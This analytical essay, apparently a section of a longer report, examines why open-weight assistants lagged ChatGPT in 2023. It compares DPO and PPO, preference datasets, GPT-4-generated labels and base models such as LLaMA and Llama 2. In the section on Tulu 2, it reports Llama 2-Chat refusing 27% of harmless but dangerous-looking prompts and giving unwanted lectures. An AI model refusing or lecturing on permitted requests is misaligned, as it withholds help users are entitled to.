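*Z*(*x*) would be hopeless to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model's loss uses only that difference. Substituting the formula into it gives a loss for the assistant itself:

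$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer about 150 times more likely than under the starting model and the rejected answer about 150 times less likely. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the expression in brackets is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss is 0.31. A reward model has the same loss when it scores the preferred answer one point higher.

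DPO needs only two networks, compared with PPO's four, and it avoids the slow part of PPO, which was generating text during training. But the model learns only from answers already in the dataset, whereas PPO can find and reinforce good answers that nobody collected.

### An experiment that varied one ingredient at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closest to the ideal test. They started with Tulu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and PPO prompts separately, and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks across six categories such as coding, safety and instruction following.

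| Ingredient changed | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 |
| Preference data | From the worst to the best of 14 datasets, using DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm | From DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Reward model | From 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| PPO prompts | Adding math and coding prompts | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The 9.5-point range for preference data overstates the data's importance because the range depends on how bad the worst dataset is. The lowest score came from Chatbot Arena votes, which reduced the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's data, the best human dataset tested, with UltraFeedback, the best overall. With 60,908 pairs from each, the scores were 57.8 and 61.0, a difference of 3.2 points.

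PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. Its largest gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 4.2 points and PPO by 5.4. On Anthropic's data, PPO led DPO by only 0.1 points, so a group limited to that data would have gained almost nothing by using PPO instead.

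(The smaller experiments agree, though the paper is confusing on this point. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better than PPO when they repeated the comparison on Llama 3, but their table has PPO ahead, with 64.9 or 65.8 compared with 64.1.)

The amount of data mattered less than its kind. Half a million pairs based on Reddit votes raised the average by 0.1 points, while half a million from Stack Exchange, the source StackLLaMA used, raised it by 1.0. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human-labeled pairs, did about as well as Anthropic's 158,530. In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, judges scored qualities such as helpfulness separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Ivison and colleagues think this explains much of the two datasets' success.

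*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes PPO as the standard algorithm for RLHF, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) calls it an important but expensive baseline for open projects. Researchers were still trying to explain why it performs differently from DPO in papers such as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025). But Ai2, where several of Ivison's co-authors worked, kept DPO in its next recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), which used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Presumably Ai2 didn't think a gain of a fraction of a point justified using PPO for the preference data.

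### Reward model accuracy and the amount of data

Meta's results are the best evidence that open projects also had too little data. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on increasing numbers of comparisons. Accuracy rose with both model size and the amount of data, and it was still rising when they stopped at 1.4 million comparisons. Groups with 100,000 comparisons were therefore probably far from the point where more data would stop helping.

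This conflicts somewhat with the HelpSteer result, where a small dataset did as well as a much larger one. The likely explanation is that Meta added the kind of comparisons it needed, on answers from its own latest models. The public datasets compare answers from unrelated sources, so adding more of that data probably has little effect.

Touvron and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of an assistant trained with fewer comparisons. They expected gains in accuracy to carry over directly to the assistant, other things being equal. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a case where they didn't. Training a reward model on a mixture of datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone raised its score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with it using PPO scored slightly lower, at 61.6 instead of 62.2. This doesn't refute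 Meta's expectation, since the mixture may have been a poor match for the assistant's own answers, but it means that rising reward-model accuracy doesn't prove the assistant would have kept improving.

Comparisons between Meta's reward model and public ones have a similar problem. On Meta's helpfulness test, Meta's reward model was 63.2% accurate and OpenAssistant's was 53.8%. In Interconnects, Lambert objected that the open community didn't consider OpenAssistant's model particularly good, and that GPT-4 was a stronger baseline. GPT-4 scored 58.6% when asked to pick the better answer, with no training on the task. Using it as the baseline cuts Meta's lead from 9.4 points to 4.6.

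Even that difference isn't due only to data. Meta's largest reward model had 70 billion parameters, while OpenAssistant's used DeBERTa V3 Large, a much smaller network. Meta also trained its model on preferences from the same pool of labelers who judged the test answers, which gave it an advantage.

Lambert's point about GPT-4 turned out to matter more than his complaint about OpenAssistant, because open projects could use GPT-4 to label their data if it predicted human preferences better than any public reward model on Meta's test.

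### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, did this on a large scale. They called data the "first and primary issue" for open projects that wanted to learn from feedback. (They were presenting a dataset, so this isn't a neutral opinion, but it agrees with the experiments above.)

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from public sources and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from weak models to GPT-4, and included gpt-3.5-turbo and all three public sizes of Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The resulting dataset contains 340,025 pairs of answers, nearly three times as many as they count in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

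By October 2023, an open group had trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and several public human datasets. It nearly matched the accuracy of Meta's much larger reward model on two public tests, with 71.0% against 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 74.0% against 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. It was further behind on a test based on Reddit votes, with 73.7% against 80.0%. Nobody could check whether it would do as well on Meta's own test, because Meta hadn't released the comparisons.

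*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) combined UltraFeedback with DPO that same month. The Hugging Face team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, on about 200,000 dialogues that gpt-3.5-turbo had written. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. Neither stage used human labelers. Experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, which would cost roughly $130 to $260 at the $4 per GPU-hour that DeepSpeed-Chat's figures imply.

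Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat's 6.86 and below gpt-3.5-turbo's 7.94. Human voters slightly preferred Llama 2-Chat. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues gave Zephyr an Arena rating of 1045 and Llama 2-Chat 1069, which means Zephyr would have won about 47% of matchups between the two. Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's scores and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 as the judge, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Zephyr was still only 24 points behind a model ten times its size, for which Meta had spent millions of dollars on labels.

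### Tulu 2 and Llama 2-Chat, two assistants with one base model

Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat have different base models, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the data. In November 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provided a better natural experiment by applying Zephyr's method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The resulting model, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, has the same base model as Meta's largest Llama 2-Chat.

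| | Llama-2-70B-chat | Tulu-2-DPO-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 27,540 from paid labelers | 326,154, about two thirds from OpenAI's models |
| Comparisons | 1,418,091, labeled by people | At most about 64,000, labeled by GPT-4 |
| Source of the compared answers | Successive versions of the assistant | 17 other models |
| Algorithm | Rejection sampling, then PPO | DPO |
| Arena rating, December 2023 | 1069 | 1105 |

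Tulu 2 was trained on less than a twentieth as many preference comparisons as Llama 2-Chat, but its rating was 36 points higher, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 55% against Llama 2-Chat. The margin of error for this gap is about 15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Tulu 2 trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 7 points, compared with 43 for Llama 2-Chat.

Too many other things changed for this comparison to show that 64,000 labels from GPT-4 are more useful than 1.4 million from people.

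The algorithm is the easiest of these explanations to rule out. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found PPO slightly better on every dataset, so using DPO probably made Tulu 2 slightly worse. That experiment used a smaller model and academic benchmarks, and Meta's version of PPO may have been different, but nothing in the results suggests that DPO caused Tulu 2's lead.

The demonstrations are a much bigger problem. More than a third of them were conversations that users had shared with ChatGPT, and others were answers or code that OpenAI's models had generated. Tulu 2 is therefore partly an imitation model. (OpenAssistant's volunteers contributed 7,708 examples, about 2%.) Ivison and colleagues also tested Tulu 2 before the DPO stage, which makes it possible to see roughly what each stage added:

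| Test | Llama-2-70B-chat | Tulu 2 70B before DPO | Tulu 2 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | 94.5% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| MT-Bench (GPT-4 as judge) | 6.86 | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 59.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 52.1% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

Tulu 2 already led in math, programming and exam questions before DPO, so that lead must have come from the demonstrations, which included about 20,000 coding examples and practice problems from GSM8K's own training set. Since code was Llama 2-Chat's best-known weakness, the lead in programming alone could have won Tulu 2 a fair number of votes.

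The two chat tests give different results for how much the preference data contributed to Tulu 2's lead over Llama 2-Chat. On AlpacaEval, Tulu 2 was well behind until DPO added 8.5 points, so the preference data accounts for all of the final lead. On MT-Bench, Tulu 2 was ahead before it was trained on any preference data, and DPO added only 0.40 points of its final 1.03-point lead. Neither test is ideal, because GPT-4 judges both. Ivison (2023), in *Camels in a changing climate*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, warns that training on GPT's answers and then using GPT-4 as the judge may inflate scores. DPO also made the answers about 40% longer. The Arena's votes would settle the matter, but the December ratings include only the DPO version.

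Refusals could also explain part of the lead. If the two models were otherwise equally good, Llama 2-Chat would have to refuse a harmless request, and lose the vote, on about 10% of prompts to give Tulu 2 a 55% win rate. Meta measured a 27% refusal rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Even at that rate, nearly two fifths of Arena prompts would have to be of that kind, which seems too many. Milder caution, such as an unwanted lecture before the answer, may have lost Llama 2-Chat further votes.

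The natural experiment is therefore good evidence that the bottleneck was data rather than the algorithm, but it can't separate the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations. A clean test would fine-tune Llama 2 on Tulu 2's demonstrations, then train two copies of the result with DPO, one on UltraFeedback and the other on Meta's comparisons. Only Meta could run this test, because its comparisons are private.

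The order of events supports the same conclusion. DPO had been public since May 2023 and Llama 2 since July, but the preference data, UltraFeedback, didn't come out until October. Tulu 2 followed in November. DPO's learning rate may also have slowed people down, since Ivison and colleagues found that it must be unusually low, 40 times lower than the one Tunstall and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. Meanwhile, PPO also produced a good assistant when a strong model supplied the preference labels. Xwin-LM 70B, an open-weight model that Tunstall and colleagues describe as trained with PPO on preferences distilled from another model, scored 95.8% on AlpacaEval, slightly above Tulu 2.

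### Whether GPT-4's labels solved the data problem or borrowed the solution

GPT-4's labels are a real substitute for human ones in some respects. In AlpacaFarm's tests, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human labelers 65% of the time, and another person did so 66% of the time. They are also far cheaper. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, and their simulated labelers, which used OpenAI's models, cost $6. At that price, labeling as many pairs as Meta did would cost about $8,500, compared with Lambert's estimate of $8 million for the human labels. (Meta's conversations were much longer, so the true cost would be higher, but still a small fraction of $8 million.)

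GPT-4's preference labels weren't quite as good as human ones, however. Dubois and colleagues ran PPO with different labels on answers to the same instructions, then had people compare the resulting models' answers with text-davinci-003's. The model trained on human labels won 55% of its comparisons, and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. A model trained on noisier simulated labels, a quarter of which the team had deliberately flipped, won 43%, slightly less than a model with no preference training. This is the cleanest evidence that label quality matters, because the algorithm and the base model stayed the same.

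Labels from GPT-4 weren't enough to make a dataset useful, either. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, AlpacaFarm's 19,465 GPT-4-labeled pairs raised the average score by only 0.1 points, compared with 4.2 for UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues had built UltraFeedback with more prompts, answers from many different models, and separate scores for each quality.

Even so, the preference data is better described as borrowed. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so GPT-4's scores reflect preferences that OpenAI had already paid people to express. UltraFeedback's answers were borrowed too. With four models drawn at random from 17 for each prompt, about 43% of prompts should have at least one answer from GPT-4 or gpt-3.5-turbo, and about 58% should have one from a Llama 2-Chat model. When one of these was the chosen answer, DPO trained Tulu 2 to write more like it. So Tulu 2 also benefited indirectly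 from Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. That makes it less surprising that Tulu 2 beat Llama 2-Chat with a twentieth of the labels.

Borrowing a stronger model's judgments works only for a project that is trying to catch up. Dubois and colleagues note that their approach assumes access to a model much more powerful than the one in training, which the developer of a leading model won't have. Open projects chasing ChatGPT had such a model from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. By May, Dubois and colleagues had published a method for collecting cheap labels from it, but the UltraFeedback dataset didn't appear until October. For at least those five months, neither the price of human labelers nor the lack of a good judge kept open projects from having a similar dataset, but someone still had to work out which prompts and answers to include.

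## Testing whether the base model was the bottleneck

Open projects had no base model close to ChatGPT's until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and the lack of one was probably their biggest obstacle in the first three months. Within six weeks of LLaMA's release, three groups had turned it into assistants, two of them for a few hundred dollars each. After that, better base models kept raising scores on tests of knowledge, math and programming, but how much people liked an assistant depended at least as much on its fine-tuning data as on its base model.

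### LLaMA and the open models before it

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, 2.8 months after ChatGPT, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the license covered only noncommercial research, and Meta considered each application separately. But CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan the next month. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators complained that the full model was online "within days".

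LLaMA was much better than the open models before it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, list these scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam test:

| Base model | Parameters | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30 billion | 26.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 33.6 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 35.1 |
| GPT-3 (not open) | 175 billion | 43.9 |
| GLM | 120 billion | 44.8 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 46.9 |
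| LLaMA | 33 billion | 57.8 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 63.4 |

OPT's score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, with less than a tenth of the parameters. A university group could fine-tune LLaMA-13B on one machine.

A larger budget for the final training run doesn't explain this improvement. LLaMA-65B took about 1.02 million GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 0.81 million for the largest OPT and 1.08 million for the largest BLOOM. Meta instead trained smaller models on far more text. Under a well-known rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget, a 10-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Training a small model this long is an inefficient use of the training budget, but it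 makes a good model that is cheaper to run and fine-tune than a larger one.

Few open projects could have paid to train a model like LLaMA themselves. At DeepSpeed-Chat's price of about $4 per GPU-hour, the final training run for LLaMA-65B would have cost about $4 million. Meta used 2,048 GPUs for about five months to develop the whole LLaMA family, which would have cost close to $30 million at the same price.

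### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

The first three well-known assistants built on LLaMA used only supervised fine-tuning, without the preference data and reinforcement learning that OpenAI also used. They therefore show what a base model can do when trained on demonstrations alone.

A Stanford group announced Alpaca on 13 March, 17 days after LLaMA. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023) names two obstacles to building an instruction-following model on an academic budget: getting a strong base model and getting good instruction data. LLaMA provided the base model. For the data, the group took 175 instructions with human-written answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

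Five students on the team then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result applies to text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT, and with so few comparisons the margin of error on the win rate is about 7 percentage points.

A larger test did not reproduce the tie. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's data and tested it on AlpacaEval, where nearly a third of the instructions came from the set the Stanford students had used. The model won only 21.4% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003.

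Vicuna-13B followed on 30 March, 3.9 months after ChatGPT. Its developers collected about 70,000 conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT chats. These were better than Alpaca's data because they came from ChatGPT itself and contained real users' questions and follow-ups, which OpenAI had needed a working product to collect. Fine-tuning took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300, partly because the team rented cheap machines that the cloud provider could take back at any time.

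LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed "90%* ChatGPT quality" in its title, with a note for the asterisk saying that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 wrote most of the 80 test questions with the team's guidance, then read two models' answers to each question side by side and scored each answer out of 10. ChatGPT scored 693 points in total and Vicuna scored 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's total.

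This percentage is easy to misread, because a poor answer still gets several points out of 10. Untuned LLaMA-13B scored 74% as many points as Vicuna, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also changed with the model it was compared to, from 704 points against Alpaca to 638 against ChatGPT.

The same post also reports that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. If some of these were ties, counting each tie as half a win would put Vicuna's score below 45%, close to the 40% that public votes implied in June. GPT-4's judgments were therefore close to the public's, but the headline number derived from them was much more flattering to Vicuna.

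Koala-13B, from the University of California, Berkeley, appeared on 3 April. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes it as LLaMA fine-tuned on selected public dialogues and reports that it performed slightly worse than Vicuna in open evaluations.

### The False Promise and the limits of imitation

All seven of Koala's developers soon joined the critics of this approach. In May, they and one more colleague published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a study of what an imitation model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, Discord chat servers and a public research dataset.

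At first the results looked excellent. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. Because that figure includes ties, the model's score could be anywhere from 35% to 70% if each tie counts as half a win. The team had also removed coding prompts, which crowdworkers couldn't judge reliably. The models would probably have done worst on those prompts.

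More imitation data hardly changed these ratings and didn't improve accuracy on exam questions, factual questions or programming tasks. Larger base models steadily improved both the ratings and accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developing better base models was the most effective way to improve open assistants.

The measurements of style help explain why the raters were so impressed. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. After fine-tuning on 150 million tokens, it used one 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself used one 83% of the time when it answered again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in a neat list with an introduction and a summary, but every item was wrong.

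But one of their experiments suggests that the right data could also matter a great deal. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fine-tuned LLaMA on those instead. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
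| 6,000 examples in the test's style | 22 | 27 |

Without fine-tuning, moving from the 7-billion-parameter base model to the 13-billion-parameter one added 3 points. The targeted examples raised the smaller model's score by 5 points and the larger model's by 7, which closed almost two thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. The smaller model with the targeted examples also scored higher than the larger model without them.

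Answer format probably explains some of these changes. The test counts only answers that exactly match the expected one, so a model's score can fall when it learns to write chatty paragraphs, or rise when it learns to answer in a few words, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. If so, LLaMA knew more than its first score suggested, and broad imitation made it forget less than the lower score suggests.

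The comparison between data and base models also depends on how widely each was varied. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than LLaMA-13B, so switching between them was bound to have a large effect. The experiment doesn't show how much a project that already has LLaMA-13B would gain from the next base model.

Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation that turned out to be important, which is that they only trained models to copy ChatGPT's answers. They note that using the stronger model for RLHF might improve the results. Zephyr's and Tulu 2's developers did something similar later that year, training their models with DPO on GPT-4's judgments.

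### LIMA's 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, a group led by Meta researchers (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about base models by fine-tuning LLaMA-65B on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from a collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers in a consistent style.

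The experiment tests the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for the later training.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with five other models' on 300 prompts:

| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or better |
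|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

Raters also preferred LIMA to the fifth model, LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples. The two have the same base model, so LIMA's advantage came from its fine-tuning data, which was 1,000 selected examples compared with Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written ones.

As in the Berkeley study, the percentages include ties. GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA, so LIMA was clearly behind. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare LIMA with ChatGPT, so their results can't show when open models matched ChatGPT. They also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. Different people wrote the training and test prompts, but the two groups had discussed the work beforehand.

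Further experiments with LLaMA-7B tested the quantity and quality of training examples separately. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold didn't improve the answers, as graded by gpt-3.5-turbo, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Conversation was similarly easy to teach. The first version of LIMA was trained without dialogues and failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed in only 1 of 46.

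These results are strong evidence that the number of demonstrations wasn't holding open projects back. They are weaker evidence about base models, because Zhou and colleagues never trained OPT or Pythia on the same 1,000 examples. The claim that LLaMA's pretraining explains LIMA's performance therefore depends on ruling out the alternative. LIMA also wasn't a finished product. It gave safe answers to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, and an unlucky sample during text generation could result in a weak answer to an ordinary question.

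### The same fine-tuning data on different base models

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared four base models of about the same size by fine-tuning each on the same mixture of seven datasets, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | Codex-Eval (programming) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | Average of six tests |
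|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 8.9 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 20.9 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 33.9 | 57.3 | 45.7 |

Replacing Pythia with LLaMA raised the average by 12 points and doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval. Even with all of this fine-tuning data, a group in December 2022 would have produced a much worse assistant than it could have three months later. A larger OPT model might have helped, but the 30-billion-parameter version scored lower on MMLU than the smallest LLaMA. The developers of the base models also chose different training text, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from using more of it.

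Wang and colleagues also varied the data, fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on 12 datasets and two mixtures. The average score ranged from 20.9 to 45.2, about as widely as it did across base models. But the lowest score came from a collection of academic language tasks, an unlikely choice for training a chatbot. Scores varied less among the more suitable choices. The ShareGPT conversations alone gave 42.0, a mixture of only human-written data gave 39.2, and adding data from OpenAI's models to that mixture gave 45.2. Most of that last gain came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge.

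With the best mixture, moving from LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-65B raised the average from 38.3 to 56.7. ChatGPT scored 72.3. The largest gap was in programming, where the 65-billion-parameter model solved 49.4% of the problems within ten attempts and ChatGPT solved 88.4%. (Wang and colleagues write that the model trailed ChatGPT on every test, but their own table has it ahead on questions in several languages, by 56.6 to 51.9.)

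Fine-tuning also improved the larger models' abilities less. It raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score by 13.3 points but LLaMA-65B's by only 0.5, and it lowered LLaMA-65B's score on a test of general reasoning by 3.7 points. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, since a large base model can already use much of that knowledge when the prompt includes a few examples.

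OpenAssistant's models are a tempting comparison because the project used several base models, but they are much harder to interpret. LMSYS published these results in June 2023 for three assistants that used the volunteers' data:

| Base model | Developer of the assistant | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | OpenAssistant | 4.32 | 27.0 |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | H2O.ai | 4.63 | 42.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | OpenAssistant | 6.41 | 56.0 |

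The LLaMA version was much better than the Pythia version, but it was also two and a half times as large, and OpenAssistant had changed the mix of fine-tuning data between the two. OpenLLaMA, an independent attempt to reproduce LLaMA, is closer to Pythia in size. It raised the MMLU score by almost 16 points but the chat score by only 0.31. OpenAssistant also trained assistants on Falcon-40B, again with different data mixes, but neither the June leaderboard nor a copy from November includes them. The project's results are therefore consistent with the base model having a large effect, but they can't be used to measure it.

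### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

By July 2023, open base models had almost caught up with GPT-3.5 on exam questions but not on programming. The Llama 2 scores come from Touvron and colleagues in the Llama 2 paper, and the LLaMA scores from the earlier paper:

| Model | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 48.1 |

HumanEval uses the same problems as Codex-Eval, but here each model gets only one attempt. Llama 2 narrowed the gap with GPT-3.5 from 6.6 points to 1.1 on MMLU and from 24.4 to 18.2 in programming. The remaining programming gap is consistent with Llama 2-Chat doing worse with the public than with Meta's raters.

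The comparison isn't quite fair to Llama 2, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned the GPT-3.5 model that was scored, and fine-tuning can raise such scores. A brief round of instruction training took LLaMA-65B from 63.4 to 68.9 on MMLU, the same score as the untuned Llama 2. In the later experiment by Wang and colleagues, most of the gain disappeared at this size, so the choice of instructions matters. OpenAI hasn't published scores for the base model behind ChatGPT, so nobody outside the company can say how far Llama 2 was from it.

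### Evidence against a base-model-only explanation

If the base model decided everything, assistants built on the same one would be about equally good. Public voters thought otherwise. Four entries in the June 2023 ratings from LMSYS use LLaMA-13B:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | Arena rating | Expected win rate against gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 826 | 15% |
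| Alpaca-13B | Answers from text-davinci-003 | 48.1 | 930 | 24% |
| Koala-13B | Selected public dialogues | 44.7 | 992 | 31% |
| Vicuna-13B | Shared ChatGPT conversations | 52.1 | 1061 | 40% |

Fine-tuning on shared conversations closed 235 points of the 304-point rating gap between LLaMA-13B and gpt-3.5-turbo, but only 5 points of the 23-point gap on MMLU. Some of the rating gain came from teaching the base model to answer questions at all, which any reasonable demonstrations would do. Comparing Alpaca with Vicuna is more informative because both could already answer questions. Vicuna was rated 131 points higher, which means it would beat Alpaca about 68% of the time.

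Better demonstrations could make up for a much weaker base model. OpenAssistant's Pythia model had a rating of 924, almost the same as Alpaca-13B's 930, although the Pythia model's MMLU score was far lower. In the site's first week, Chiang and colleagues had rated the Pythia model 57 points higher than Alpaca, but those ratings were based on only 4,700 votes across nine models.

The size of the base model affected votes less than the fine-tuning data did. In a copy of the November 2023 leaderboard on Hugging Face, the Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had ratings of 1008, 1026 and 1072. Meta had trained all three in much the same way. The tenfold increase in size added 64 points, about half the difference between using Alpaca's data and using Vicuna's. This probably understates the effect of size, since Meta trained the smaller models on the largest one's answers.

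The most striking case is Falcon-180B-chat, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had built one of the largest open-weight models available. On the same November leaderboard, it scored 68.0 on MMLU, close to gpt-3.5-turbo's 70.0 and well above Vicuna-33B's 59.2. But Falcon's rating was 1031 and Vicuna's was 1095, so voters would be expected to prefer Falcon to Vicuna only 41% of the time. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, was also rated 13 points above Falcon, though a gap that small may be due to chance.

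This doesn't prove that Falcon was a better base model with worse fine-tuning. MMLU measures only part of what makes a base model useful, and Falcon may have been weaker at conversation or code. Vicuna had also learned from ChatGPT's answers, and the Berkeley study showed that ChatGPT's style can easily impress people who don't check the facts.

Human raters can also disagree with a preference test that favors style. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on the full mixture had a win rate of 48.6% against text-davinci-003, compared with 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. But when 18 researchers and students judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, the larger model did better. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, AlpacaEval scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the number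 of different words and word pieces in the answers. GPT-4's preferences therefore probably overstate the advantage of good fine-tuning data over a better base model, and perhaps Chatbot Arena's ratings do too.

A missing base model also can't explain all of the delay for Vicuna-33B, which nearly reached parity. Its base, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, had been available since February 2023, so about four of Vicuna-33B's seven months of lag came after the base model existed. Tulu 2's base model was also four months old when Tulu 2 matched gpt-3.5-turbo. In programming, however, even Llama 2 remained far behind GPT-3.5, so a project that wanted to match ChatGPT for programmers still had good reason to wait for a better base model.
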